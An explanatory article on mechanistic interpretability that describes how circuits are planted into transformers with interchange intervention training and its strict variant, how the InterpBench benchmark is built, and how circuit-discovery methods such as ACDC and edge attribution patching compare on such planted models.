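# Training known circuits into chosen components, compared with distributed computation in naturally trained models

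## Circuits, interventions and what it means for a computation to be distributed

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computations inside a neural network to explain its behaviour. Researchers have developed many methods for arriving at claims such as "these three parts of the network find the name that comes next in the sentence", but checking those claims is harder. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, engineers choose how a network learns but not what it learns, so nobody has a correct account of the finished network to check the claims against.

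One remedy is to make a network whose mechanism is known in advance. Experimenters write down a small algorithm, decide which part of the network will carry out each step, and train or construct the network to match. The mechanism they put in is a planted circuit. A natural model is a network trained only on its task or on text, with no supervision of its internal parts. If an interpretability method recovers planted circuits, we have some reason to trust it, but how much depends on whether natural models also carry out their computations in a few identifiable places. Many researchers think natural models are more "distributed" than that, though they use the word in several different senses.

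### The parts of a transformer

The networks in question are mostly transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each one. GPT-2 small, an early language model that interpretability researchers still use a great deal, keeps 768 numbers per token and has 12 layers. Each layer computes updates and adds them to the list. This running total is the residual stream, and after layer ℓ it equals

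h_ℓ = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + (Attn_2 + MLP_2) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ),

where h_0 encodes the input tokens, and Attn_k and MLP_k are the outputs of the two kinds of block in layer k.

The attention block contains several parallel attention heads. Each head computes how much weight one token position should give to the others, then copies a transformed, weighted mixture of their contents to that position. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to produce its update. The intermediate numbers are the layer's neurons. Heads, MLP layers and single neurons all count as components.

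Because the residual stream is a sum, a researcher can replace one component's contribution with another. For the same reason, several components can share a computation. Two heads can each add half of a number, and every later layer will receive the whole number.

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a given behaviour. The standard example, which Barez and colleagues retell, comes from a two-layer attention-only network that predicts C when given the sequence A B C A B. A head in the first layer records at each position which token came just before it, so the position of C is marked "B came before". At the final B, a head in the second layer attends to the position with that mark and raises the probability of C. Those two heads and the link between them are the circuit. Researchers choose how finely to divide the network. *MechRL*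 (2026), a paper on automated circuit search, uses heads and MLP layers as the units and calls this a modelling choice; other researchers use neurons or directions in the residual stream.

### Swapping and removing activations

To find out what a component does, researchers change its activations (the numbers it produces on a given input) and observe the effect on the output. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu et al., 2021) explains the most informative version of this method using a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. Suppose the network first computes s = x + y, stores it at some location L, and then adds z. This algorithm, written as a graph of variables, is the high-level model, and the pairing of s with L is part of the alignment map.

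The test uses two inputs, a base (1, 2, 3) and a source (4, 5, 6). In an interchange intervention, the researcher runs the network on the source and records the activations at L, then runs it on the base while overwriting L with the recorded activations. The same swap in the high-level model sets s to 4 + 5 = 9, so the answer becomes 9 + 3 = 12. If the network also outputs 12, and agrees with the high-level model for every other pair of inputs, then L plays the causal role of s. An output of 6 would instead mean that L had no influence on the result, 15 that L already held the complete total, and 9 that the swap had transferred only one of the first two numbers. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of swaps on which the network and the high-level model agree.

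Geiger and colleagues contrast this with probing, in which a researcher trains a small classifier to predict a value from the activations. A probe can succeed even on activations that have no effect on the output.

Often the researcher has no prediction about a new answer and only wants to know whether a component matters. Ablation tests this by removing the component's information, commonly in one of three ways. Suppose a head writes 5 on the current input, and 1, 3, 5 and 7 on a reference set of four inputs. Zero ablation replaces the 5 with 0, mean ablation replaces it with the reference mean of 4, and resample ablation replaces it with the head's value on some other input, perhaps 1. Resample ablation is the same operation as an interchange intervention.

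The choice of replacement value affects which components appear to matter. Zero is an arbitrary value, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes, and there is no reason to expect it to be neutral for the network. Because all components share one residual stream, zeroing an irrelevant head can push later components outside their usual range. In *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024), zero ablation meant that more components had to be kept to preserve performance. Using the mean is less disruptive, but the component may never produce that value. Resampling avoids that problem but can miss essential components. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) points out that a component the task depends on may behave identically on both inputs of a pair, so swapping its activations changes nothing.

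Ablation also gives the usual score for a circuit, its faithfulness. The researcher ablates everything outside the circuit and measures how much of the original behaviour remains. *Who Wins the Conflict?* (2026), a study of audio language models, uses a typical formula:

faithfulness = (score with only the circuit intact − score on the other input) / (score of the full network − score on the other input).

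If the full network prefers the right answer by 4 points, shows no preference on the other input, and still prefers the right answer by 3 points with only the circuit intact, the faithfulness is 0.75. This score depends on both the circuit and the ablation method. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) rescored a well-known GPT-2 small circuit that picks the right name to complete a sentence, and found that faithfulness was systematically lower with resample ablation than with mean ablation. The difference was statistically significant when the researchers ablated whole components, but not when they ablated connections. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) therefore evaluates a circuit only with a stated rule for replacing everything outside it.

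### Four senses of "distributed"

The adding network can show how the meanings of the word differ. The base input is still (1, 2, 3) and the source input is still (4, 5, 6), so s is 3 on the base and 9 on the source. If the swap of s succeeds, the network outputs 12.

**A variable split across heads or layers.** Suppose head A adds x to the running total and head B adds y. Swapping A alone gives 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, and only swapping both gives 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, because neither head carries the sum x + y by itself. A computation can also be spread across layers, with no clear point at which it is complete. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, fine-tuned GPT-2 small to add three numbers and found that between layers 4 and 11 the sum of any two of them only partly matched the network's state.

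**A variable carried by a direction that crosses many neurons.** Suppose that a layer has two neurons and stores s along the direction (0.6, 0.8), so that s = 3 appears as (1.8, 2.4) and s = 9 as (5.4, 7.2). Later layers recover s by projecting onto that direction. Swapping the first neuron alone leaves (5.4, 2.4), which projects to 5.16, and the network outputs 8.16, the right answer to no sum in the example. The remedy is to swap the projection and leave everything at right angles to it alone:

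new activations = base + (source projection − base projection) × direction,

which here is (1.8, 2.4) + 6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (5.4, 7.2), and the answer is 12. Pîslar and colleagues call the general form, with several directions at once, a distributed interchange intervention. Distributed alignment search (DAS) is a method that learns which directions to use.

A variable like this is distributed across neurons but localized by layer. It makes sense to look for such directions in the residual stream because no operation in the architecture singles out individual coordinates there. Inside an MLP layer, however, the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so single neurons are more likely to be meaningful units.

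A feature is, roughly, a pattern of activation that represents a concept, and superposition is the storage of more features than there are dimensions. For example, two neurons can store three features along the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). When only the first feature is active, the projections onto the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so a later layer that ignores negative values recovers that feature alone. When the first two are active together, the projection onto each of their directions is only about 0.5. The arrangement therefore works well for features that rarely occur together, but it makes it hard to intervene on one feature without affecting the others, because raising the first feature by 1 lowers the projection onto each of the other two directions by 0.5.

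Both neurons in this example are polysemantic, meaning they respond to more than one feature. Polysemantic neurons are common in language models, but they aren't proof of superposition. Barez and colleagues treat superposition in large models as a hypothesis, and cite work in which neurons became polysemantic even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

**Duplicate or backup copies.** Now suppose heads A and B both compute the whole of s, and a later layer uses the larger of the two values. Zeroing either head leaves the output at 6, so neither seems necessary, although zeroing both reduces it to 3. Yet overwriting either head with 9 gives 12, which makes each head seem to be in full control. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves, for an idealized network, that this can happen with any number of copies from two upwards,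 so that patching any one copy flips a decision but ablating any one copy doesn't. Testing faithfulness doesn't settle which head matters, because a circuit consisting of A and the later layer still outputs 6 with B zeroed and looks perfectly faithful, and so does the same circuit with A and B exchanged.

A backup copy is harder to detect. Head B might write s only when A's contribution is missing. On an ordinary run, B then writes nothing and a swap at A gives exactly 12, so by the interchange test, s is in A alone. We can detect B's role only by removing A.

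These senses call for different evidence. Whether one head or ten perform a task is a question about splits and copies, while the objection that heads and neurons are the wrong units is based on the other two senses. Evidence from a network could fully answer the question without answering the objection.

### Why researchers plant circuits

*INTERPBENCH* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) describes the problem that planted circuits are meant to solve. A method for finding circuits is valid if it distinguishes true circuits from false ones, but nobody knows the true circuits in the models that people care about. Researchers had been comparing the methods' output with circuits worked out by hand, which is laborious and may be unreliable. With a planted circuit, they can mechanically compare the components and connections that the method reports with those that the experimenters put in,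 and count the matches and mismatches.

The most direct way to plant a circuit is to compile it into the weights, without training. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presented a compiler that produces transformer weights from a program written in RASP, a small language for describing what transformers compute. Operations that change each position's value separately become MLP layers, and operations that gather values from selected positions become attention heads. Each variable gets its own subspace of the residual stream, orthogonal to the others and reserved for it throughout the network. One example program computes, at every position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x"; for the input x a c x, the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. In the compiled network, one MLP layer marks the x's and one attention head averages the marks. Of the residual stream's 14 dimensions, 12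 hold the input and the other two hold one variable each, and nothing in the stream is distributed in any of the four senses.

Gupta and colleagues point out that most weights and activations in a Tracr network are zero and that none of its features are in superposition, so a method could do well on these networks by exploiting regularities that natural models lack. Lindner and colleagues had themselves described success on compiled models as a minimum bar, not full validation. They also tried to make the networks more realistic by training a projection that compressed the residual stream into fewer dimensions, with all other weights frozen. The x-counting network still worked with 6 dimensions instead of 14. A sorting network kept nearly perfect accuracy, but its layer outputs no longer closely matched the original's (their average cosine similarity was about 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match).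 The program had used one dimension for each possible target position of a token, and training replaced these with a single number. So even though only the projection was trained, the program no longer described the network's computation exactly.

Later test networks aim to have both learned weights and a reliable record of the circuit they implement. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) introduced interchange intervention training (IIT), which trains a network to respond to swaps as the high-level model does. Strict IIT (SIIT) also penalizes any change in the output when parts with no assigned variable are swapped. This raises the questions of whether assigning each variable to a chosen component forces a localization that natural models lack, and whether methods validated on such networks are biased toward reporting localized structure even where the computation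 is distributed.

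## How intervention training assigns an algorithm's variables to components

Interchange interventions can test a finished network against a high-level model. Interchange intervention training (IIT) makes the same comparison during training and corrects the network when the two disagree. A researcher can choose an attention head to hold the sum s = x + y, rather than search for the sum after training. Training then adjusts the weights until swaps at that head have the same effect as swapping s in the high-level model.

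### Swapping activations during training

To train the adding network, the researcher first writes down the high-level model and chooses an alignment map, which stays fixed throughout training. The map could, for example, assign s to the second head of layer 3. The program then draws a base input, (1, 2, 3), and a source input, (4, 5, 6), and makes the same swap in both models. The high-level model's answer is again 12, but an untrained network might output 7. The loss measures the gap between 7 and 12, and the optimizer changes the weights to reduce it. The program repeats this with new input pairs until the two models agree.

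In symbols, the loss in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* is

L_IIT = Σ Loss( IntInv(H, base, source, V), IntInv(N, base, source, Π(V)) ),

where the sum runs over pairs of inputs. H is the high-level model, N is the network, and V is a variable of H. Π is the alignment map, so Π(V) is the set of activations assigned to V. IntInv(H, base, source, V) is the output of H on the base input when V has the value it would take on the source input, and the other IntInv term is the same thing for the network. Loss is an ordinary measure of disagreement, such as squared error for numbers or cross-entropy for categories. When H has several intermediate variables, there is one such sum for each, and training swaps one variable at a time.

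The error signal travels backwards from the output, as in ordinary training, but part of it passes through the swapped activations into the source run that produced them. The weights that computed those activations so receive corrections through both the source run and the base run. Training therefore changes both how the chosen head computes s and how later layers use it.

If the loss is zero for every pair, every swap gives the same answer in both models. The loss can be above zero even when all the answers match, because it is computed from the network's raw scores, which can differ from their ideal values even when the final answer is right.

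A network can also give correct answers without having the assigned structure. A tiny network in the original IIT paper computes the logical "and" of two inputs, each 0 or 1, with two hidden units:

h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂ and h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂.

The network answers "true" when h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1. The totals for the four possible inputs are 0, 0.5, 0.55 and 1.05, so it answers all four correctly. The alignment map pairs x₁ with h₁ and x₂ with h₂. If the base input is (0, 1) and the values of x₁ and h₁ are swapped in from the source input (1, 0), the high-level model has x₁ = x₂ = 1 and answers "true", but the network's total is 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95, so it answers "false". Six of the 32 possible swaps fail, which gives an interchange intervention accuracy of 81.25%.

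One training step on a failing pair raised the two large weights to about 0.50 and 0.55 and adjusted the output weights and threshold. All 32 swaps then succeeded, and the answers on ordinary inputs stayed the same. The two weights of 0.05 also didn't change, so each hidden unit still carried a trace of the other input along with its own variable.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) also scores swaps against a high-level model, but it leaves the network's weights unchanged. The *pyvene* software library for interventions (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) implements both methods. It trains only the intervention for DAS, while for IIT it trains the network's own weights, with swaps at a layer the researcher has picked. A high interchange score after IIT therefore shows that training worked, but it isn't evidence of where an ordinary network would have stored the variable.

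IIT doesn't check whether the high-level causal model is correct either. Esponera and Cinà (2025), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction*, warn that training will fit the network to this model even if it is wrong. They worked from a simulator of glucose and insulin in people with type 1 diabetes. Collapsing the simulator's many time steps into one created loops between some of its variables, so they deleted the terms that caused the loops and trained their main network on the changed version.

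### Which parts received variables

Most of the original IIT experiments assigned variables to pieces of a layer. In one, an image-recognition network was given four handwritten digits in a grid, and the top-left digit determined which of the other three was the answer. The researchers assigned each digit's identity to the matching quadrant of an early layer. Another network followed written commands to walk to an object in a grid world. The researchers split its 75-number encoding of the noun into three slices of 25 for the object's size, colour and shape. They split a later state of 100 numbers into halves for the vertical and horizontal distances to the object. In BERT, an early transformer language model, they assigned the logical relation between two phrases to the whole vector at one verb's position in a chosen layer.

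Some assignments worked much better than others. In the image network, each digit had to be assigned to the quadrant directly above it, and assignments to layers near the output were ineffective. In BERT, assignments to the first few layers gave lower accuracy, while those from layer 6 onwards gave nearly perfect scores. Even ordinary training gave the image network an interchange accuracy of 88.80% on its training inputs, which the researchers attribute to an architecture that keeps information in its original place. IIT was therefore partly reinforcing a localization that the architecture already favoured. It raised accuracy to 99.00% on the training inputs, and from 20.60% to 94.85% on test inputs that put digits in positions where they had never appeared during training.

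*Inducing Character-level Structure in Subword-based Language Models with Type-level Interchange Intervention Training* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) assigned variables to smaller pieces of a language model, T5-small. The model reads text as tokens that usually contain several letters, rather than letter by letter, and represents each token as a vector of 512 numbers. The researchers gave each letter in a token its own slot of 16 numbers. With a maximum of 16 letters, the slots take up 256 numbers, and the other 256 were left for everything else.

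Huang and colleagues also allowed swaps between different slots. For example, reversing "abc" gives "cba", but if the first letter of "def" is copied into the third slot of "abc", the answer should change to "dba". Because any letter can move to any slot, training favours a code for "d" that is the same in every position. When they plotted the slots' contents in two dimensions, the contents grouped by letter, even across different tokens. The corresponding numbers in a model without IIT showed no grouping. The arrangement in slots came from the training, though an ordinary model could still hold information about letters elsewhere in the vector or in another form.

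Esponera and Cinà used whole modules instead. Their main network has 13 small modules, one for each variable of the simulator, connected according to the simulator's graph.

### The gap that strict training closes

The swaps in all of these experiments involved only the parts with assigned variables, so the loss did not directly constrain the rest of the network. Gupta and colleagues illustrate the problem with a three-component network that computes 3x + 2, in which only one component has an assigned variable. The other two components can also affect the output even when the network is right on every input and the assigned component passes every swap.

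The IIT loss can be zero even when a variable is split across several components. Suppose component A computes 3x, later components B and C copy A's value, and the output is the average of all three plus 2. On the base input x = 1, each component holds 3 and the output is 5. On the source input x = 4, each holds 12 and the output is 14. If we replace A's base value with its source value, B and C copy the new value and the network outputs 14, which matches the high-level model, so the loss is zero. But swapping B alone gives (3 + 12 + 3)/3 + 2 = 8. The loss doesn't reflect this because IIT never swaps B or C.

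Strict IIT (SIIT) adds a strictness loss to rule this out:

L_strict = Σ Loss( y_base, IntInv(N, base, source, U) ),

where y_base is the correct output for the base input and U is a component with no assigned variable. The high-level model isn't needed here, because a swap at U should leave the answer unchanged. When we swap B in the example, the target is 5 and the output is 8, so with squared error the loss is 9. Training can reduce it by making the output depend less on B.

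The behaviour loss covers ordinary runs, with no swaps:

L_behaviour = Σ Loss( y_base, N(base) ).

Gupta and colleagues include it so that the network doesn't become good at answering with swapped activations and bad at the task itself.

The original algorithm uses the three losses in turn. For each pair of inputs, it picks a random variable of the high-level model, makes the swap in both models, and updates the weights to reduce the IIT loss. It then picks one unassigned component, swaps it, and updates the weights to reduce the strictness loss. Finally, it runs the network normally and updates the weights to reduce the behaviour loss.

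Each loss has a weight, and the IIT and strictness losses can compete. In a trial on four tasks, average results were best when the strictness loss had half the weight of the other two. With a lower weight, swapping an unassigned component changed the answer more often, while a higher weight led to more disagreements with the high-level model at the assigned components. Gupta and colleagues used 0.4 for nine of their 16 main models and values between 0.5 and 10 for the others.

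### How InterpBench builds its models

For 85 of InterpBench's 86 models, the high-level model is a transformer that the Tracr compiler produced from a short program. Its variables are its attention heads and MLP layers. The programs do things like count tokens, remove repeated tokens or compute the fraction of x's so far. Gupta and colleagues obtained 26 of the programs by prompting GPT-4 and took the other 59 from TracrBench, an existing collection.

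The trained networks have the same layers as the compiled ones but up to four heads per layer, whereas compiled networks usually have one or two. The extra heads are components for the strictness loss to act on. Each compiled MLP layer corresponds to the MLP in the same layer of the trained network, and each compiled head corresponds to a randomly selected head in the same layer. If the compiled network has one head in layer 2 and the trained network has four, one of the four receives the variable and the other three must not affect the answer. The choice among the four is arbitrary because they all have the same architecture and start with random weights.

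The remaining model performs indirect object identification, a name-completion task studied in GPT-2 small. Given a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Gupta and colleagues simplified the published circuit to three steps. The first detects a repeated name, the second passes that name along as one to avoid, and the third raises the probability of all other names. Their network has six layers of four heads each, and they assigned each step to an entire layer. Training therefore doesn't determine which heads, or how many, perform that layer's step. The IIT and strictness losses apply only at the last token and carry ten times the weight of the ordinary prediction loss at the other tokens.

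Gupta and colleagues trained the 16 main program-based models until interchange intervention accuracy and a strict version of it both reached 100% on validation inputs. The strict version is the proportion of swaps at unassigned components that leave the output unchanged. Among the 69 models they added later, the lowest scores were 99.900% for swaps at assigned components and 99.623% for swaps at unassigned ones.

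These scores don't measure how much of an algorithm a task requires. Anders and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits*, reviewed the tasks that were public at the time and found that some didn't work as intended and others were pure memorization. They considered five the most robust: computing the fraction of x's, comparing the numbers of open and closed brackets, classifying tokens by frequency, removing consecutive duplicates, and extracting unique tokens. All five combine information from several positions in the input. Many of the other tasks transform each token separately, for example by checking whether its length is odd, which a lookup table can do. Assigning a lookup table to an MLP layer is much easier than assigning a multi-step algorithm to several heads and layers.

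### Effects of components inside and outside the circuit

To test whether the strictness loss matters, Gupta and colleagues compared Tracr, IIT and SIIT versions of the 16 main tasks. They trained the IIT models in the same way as the SIIT models, but with the strictness loss weighted at zero. They then swapped each head and MLP layer in turn and recorded its node effect, the proportion of swaps after which the network no longer gave the correct answer for the base input. For tasks with numerical answers, they counted a difference of 0.05 or more as a change. A component outside the circuit should have an effect near zero, and a component inside it should have about the same effect as its counterpart in the Tracr network.

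In seven tasks selected at random for a detailed comparison, components outside the circuit had consistently high effects in the IIT models but low effects in the SIIT and Tracr models. Across all 16 tasks, the largest effect of any outside component in an SIIT model was 0.09, and in 12 of the tasks every outside component had an effect that rounded to 0.00. The two largest values, 0.09 and 0.04, came from the tasks on x's and on unique tokens, which are among the five tasks that Anders and Garriga-Alonso considered robust.

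In 11 of the 16 tasks, every component in the circuit had an effect of 1.00. Effects varied more in the other five. The median was 0.14 in the task of extracting unique tokens, and at least one circuit component had no effect in a task that copies the input. A low value doesn't necessarily mean that training failed, since a component may behave identically on both inputs of a pair, and a compiled program can contain steps that rarely matter.

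A change in the final answer is a coarse measure, so Gupta and colleagues also looked at the probabilities that the networks gave to possible answers in five tasks. They used the formula

(d_swap − d_base) / (d_source − d_base),

where d is the KL divergence, a measure of distance between probability distributions, from the correct answer for the base input. The three values of d come from the network's output after the swap, on the base input and on the source input. The score is 0 if the swap has no effect, and 1 if it moves the output as far from the correct answer as running the network on the source input would. Most of the IIT models again had high scores outside the circuit, while the SIIT models showed a clear separation between components inside and outside.

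The IIT and SIIT models differ only in the strictness loss, so this is good evidence that the strictness loss causes the separation. It is weaker evidence that the networks contain only the intended circuit. The test swaps activations at a single component, as the training did, so it mainly shows that the training succeeded and carries over to new inputs. Other interventions can give different results, and some components outside the circuit did have effects when Gupta and colleagues set their activations to zero.

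### Swapping several unused components together

Anders and Garriga-Alonso suspected that a network could get around the original strictness loss, because it swaps only one unassigned component at a time. They suggested that the network could learn to compare several copies of a value and ignore the one that differed.

For example, the 3x + 2 network could add 2 to the median of A, B and C instead of their average. With x = 1 as the base input and x = 4 as the source, swapping B alone gives the values 3, 12 and 3. The median is still 3, so the output stays at 5 and the strictness loss is zero. Swapping A also gives the correct output, 14, because B and C copy the new value. But swapping B and C together gives 3, 12 and 12, which changes the output to 14. The unassigned components therefore jointly control the answer, even though neither can change it alone.

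To prevent this, Anders and Garriga-Alonso include each unassigned component in the swap independently, with 50% probability. With two such components, a quarter of the draws swap both and expose the loophole. Gupta and colleagues adopted this change for the 69 later models in InterpBench, but they trained the 16 main models, which they used to compare circuit-finding methods, with the original version.

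Anders and Garriga-Alonso presented the loophole as speculation and didn't report finding a network that used it. One result for the 16 main models is compatible with it. When Gupta and colleagues replaced the activations of all components outside the circuit with their means at the same time, accuracy ranged from 63% to 100% on the 14 classification tasks and was 0% and 52.5% on the two tasks with numerical answers. Gupta and colleagues note that replacing so many activations together can put a network in a state it never normally reaches. The numerical tasks also have a strict error tolerance. Raising it from 0.05 to 0.25 increased the x-counting model's accuracy from 0% to 84.1%. The drop in accuracy could therefore come from many small disturbances, without any backup copies.

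Anders and Garriga-Alonso also changed how the optimizer uses the three losses. Gupta and colleagues had found that updating the weights three times per batch, once for each loss, worked better than updating them once on the summed losses. Anders and Garriga-Alonso reproduced this finding but were troubled by it, because training was moving between three objectives when it should have been minimizing a single one.

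They suspected that the cause was the memory in Adam, the optimizer. Adam scales each weight's update using a running average of the squares of past gradients, and a setting called β₂ controls how slowly that average forgets. At the default of 0.999, it covers roughly the last 1,000 updates, and at 0.9 only about the last 10. With β₂ at 0.9, training on the combined loss

L = w₁L_behaviour + w₂L_IIT + w₃L_strict

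converged with a single update per batch. Gupta and colleagues used this method for the later models too, and report that it made training more stable.

Anders and Garriga-Alonso set w₂ to 1 and the other two weights to 0.4. They reasoned that the behaviour and strictness losses both reward the right answer but conflict, because the behaviour loss encourages the network to use all its components and the strictness loss encourages it to do without some. They also made the stopping rule more demanding by averaging interchange accuracy over all the assigned components, whereas the earlier code had measured it at only one per validation batch. They still left open the question of how to establish that the unused components make no meaningful contribution. They used the revised training to build models in which several circuits share an MLP layer.

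### What the objective fixes and what it leaves free

When SIIT succeeds, only the assigned components can make the answer differ between task inputs. Gupta and colleagues describe the other components as constant across the task's inputs, but the loss doesn't quite require that. An unassigned head can still write the value of x to the residual stream in a direction that doesn't affect later layers. A probe could then recover x from that head, even though swapping the head's output between inputs wouldn't change the answer.

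An unassigned component can also make a fixed contribution. In the 3x + 2 network, it could supply the 2. Every swap would then replace a 2 with another 2, so the strictness loss would be zero, but zeroing the component would reduce the output from 5 to 3 when x = 1. The training swaps all come from task inputs, so the loss does not directly limit what unassigned components do with other inputs.

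The network can encode a variable in many ways inside its assigned component. An MLP layer can spread the variable over hundreds of neurons or encode it in just one. An attention head can encode it in the positions it attends to, the information it copies from them, or both. Gupta and colleagues did not supervise these internal parts of the heads, and they count the whole head as found when a circuit-finding method reports one of them. A variable in InterpBench can therefore be localized to a component and still be distributed across neurons or directions within it.

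In the early IIT models, Huang and colleagues chose which 16 numbers would hold each letter, a much finer assignment than a whole head, but they used no strictness loss to stop other parts of the network from influencing the answer. Gupta and colleagues suggest combining fine assignment with a strictness loss by applying SIIT to subspaces, which would make it possible to test methods such as DAS.

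SIIT also constrains the connections (edges) between components only indirectly. Gupta and colleagues score methods on how well they recover the correct list of edges for each InterpBench model, but SIIT training swaps the outputs of whole components. Each swap changes what every later component receives from the swapped one, so no term in the loss tests a single connection separately.

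## The view that planted circuits are a fair minimum test

Researchers have scored many circuit-finding methods against the circuit found by hand for name completion (indirect object identification) in GPT-2 small. Gupta and colleagues argue that such a circuit isn't ground truth, because nobody can confirm that it is correct.

They tested the published circuit with the measure they had used on their own models, the proportion of swaps that make the answer wrong. Over 10,000 sentences, swapping a single component made the answer wrong 2.8% of the time on average for components in the circuit and 0.9% for components outside it. Some outside components mattered more than some inside ones. These averages leave out the first MLP layer, where swaps made the answer wrong 99.9% of the time. The original study hadn't examined that layer, so the usual list of circuit components doesn't include it.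 In the planted model for the same task, the median for components in the circuit was 99%, and no component outside it exceeded 0.1%.

These numbers weaken the case for the hand-made answer key, but they also show how different GPT-2 small is from the planted model. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the low effects in GPT-2 small may mean that its circuit is more spread out or more redundant. If so, the planted model is easier to score partly because its circuit is less spread out or less redundant.

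### One doubt in place of many

With a known circuit, researchers can calculate a method's precision (the share of reported connections that are in the circuit) and recall (the share of the circuit's connections that the method reports). Faithfulness can't replace these scores because a subnetwork can preserve the model's behaviour without containing the right connections. For *MIB* (2025), a benchmark that also covers language models such as Llama 3.1, researchers trained their own planted name-completion model because they considered faithfulness too fuzzy. Researchers also know from the source program what each component is for. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) uses this information to score language-model agents on how well they explain the parts of a given InterpBench circuit.

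A more general argument for planting circuits is that it helps address doubts about claims to have found a circuit in a natural model. The ablation may have been misleading, a backup copy may have gone unnoticed, or the prompts may have been unrepresentative. If the same method reliably recovers known circuits from test networks, most of these doubts reduce to whether the test networks are realistic enough.

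It is hard to remove the doubt about whether a network trained to use a chosen algorithm still resembles an ordinary network, because we can't be sure which algorithm a network has learned if it trains freely.

### The realism test

Gupta and colleagues addressed this by checking whether a circuit-finding method behaves similarly on planted and natural models. They used ACDC (Automated Circuit Discovery), which starts at the output and works backwards through the connections. At each connection, it replaces the information passing through and measures the change in the output. If the change is below a chosen threshold, ACDC removes the connection and tests the remaining ones without it. A higher threshold leaves a smaller circuit.

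For each task, they ran ACDC on a compiled Tracr network, an SIIT network and a natural network at a range of thresholds. At each threshold, they set the components ACDC had rejected to their mean activations and measured the remaining accuracy. This produced an accuracy-against-threshold curve for each network.

In 11 randomly selected tasks, the natural network's curve correlated consistently more closely with the SIIT network's curve than with the Tracr network's. In a separate comparison averaged over five tasks, the correlation was 0.80 for SIIT and 0.57 for Tracr. Correlation ignores the overall level of a curve, so two networks could correlate perfectly while one lost far more accuracy than the other. Average accuracy across thresholds was also most similar for the SIIT and natural networks on all 16 main tasks. In the x-counting task, the weights of one layer had nearly the same histogram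 in the SIIT and natural networks, and a very different one in the Tracr network.

ACDC also tended to recover the circuit more accurately from Tracr networks than from SIIT networks. This supports the earlier suspicion that compiled networks make methods look better than they are, and is a good reason to prefer SIIT models for testing.

The evidence that SIIT models organize a computation the way natural ones do is weaker. Accuracy generally falls in any network as ACDC removes more of it, so some correlation is expected, and even the Tracr networks reached 0.57. The curves also don't show which components ACDC kept. If an SIIT network holds the sum s in one head and a natural network splits it between two, both can lose accuracy at the same threshold.

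The natural networks in this test may well have been unusually localized themselves. To keep the number of connections equal, Gupta and colleagues gave the SIIT and natural networks the same architecture as the Tracr network, which usually has only one or two heads per layer. The natural networks therefore had few spare heads to spread a computation across, and each learned only one small task. A close match with them doesn't show whether SIIT models resemble a network with hundreds of heads that learns many tasks at once.

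The five-task comparison also included networks trained with plain IIT, without the strictness loss. Their correlation with the natural networks was 0.86, slightly higher than for SIIT. Gupta and colleagues think this is probably because IIT leaves the unassigned components unconstrained, but they consider the differences between SIIT and IIT too small to support substantial claims. If the difference is real, the strictness loss that keeps the computation within the planted circuit also makes the network slightly less similar to natural ones.

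### How the discovery methods ranked

Gupta and colleagues compared five methods on the 16 main models. These included ACDC and two versions of subnetwork probing, which uses gradient descent to learn how much of each part to keep, with a penalty for keeping too much. One version does this for components and the other for connections.

The remaining two methods are versions of edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates the effect of a swap without performing it separately for each connection. It multiplies the change in the activation by the gradient of an error measure L:

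score = (activation on other input − activation on original input) × slope of L on the original input.

For an activation with many numbers, EAP adds up these products. EAP with integrated gradients replaces the single slope with the average slope at several points between the two inputs. Gupta and colleagues used 10.

Edge AUROC measures how well each method ranks connections. It is the probability that the method scores a randomly chosen connection in the true circuit higher than a randomly chosen connection outside it. A perfect ranking gets 1 and a random one about 0.5. The table compares ACDC with the other methods. The effect size is the probability that a randomly chosen AUROC from ACDC's 16 results is higher than a randomly chosen one from the other method's results, with ties counting as half.

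| Method compared with ACDC | p-value | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.00006 | 0.91 |
| Subnetwork probing on components | 0.0004 | 0.74 |
| Subnetwork probing on connections | 0.028 | 0.54 |
| EAP with integrated gradients | 0.099 | 0.56 |

ACDC clearly beat plain EAP and component-level probing, but its difference from EAP with integrated gradients wasn't statistically significant. Earlier researchers compared ACDC with subnetwork probing on a handful of tasks, some with hand-made reference circuits, and found no clear winner. A larger set of known circuits can help settle such comparisons.

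The size of ACDC's lead over subnetwork probing depends on which version of probing it is compared with. Component-level probing doesn't score connections, so Gupta and colleagues counted a connection as found whenever both of its ends were. The method therefore can't reject a false connection between two true components. Against connection-level probing, ACDC's effect size is only 0.54, close to even. An unpaired test on 16 results per method wouldn't produce the low p-value in that row from such a small effect. The p-values fit a paired test, in which a small advantage can be significant if it is fairly consistent from task to task. On one task, checking whether a token's length is odd or even, ACDC lost to every method except plain EAP.

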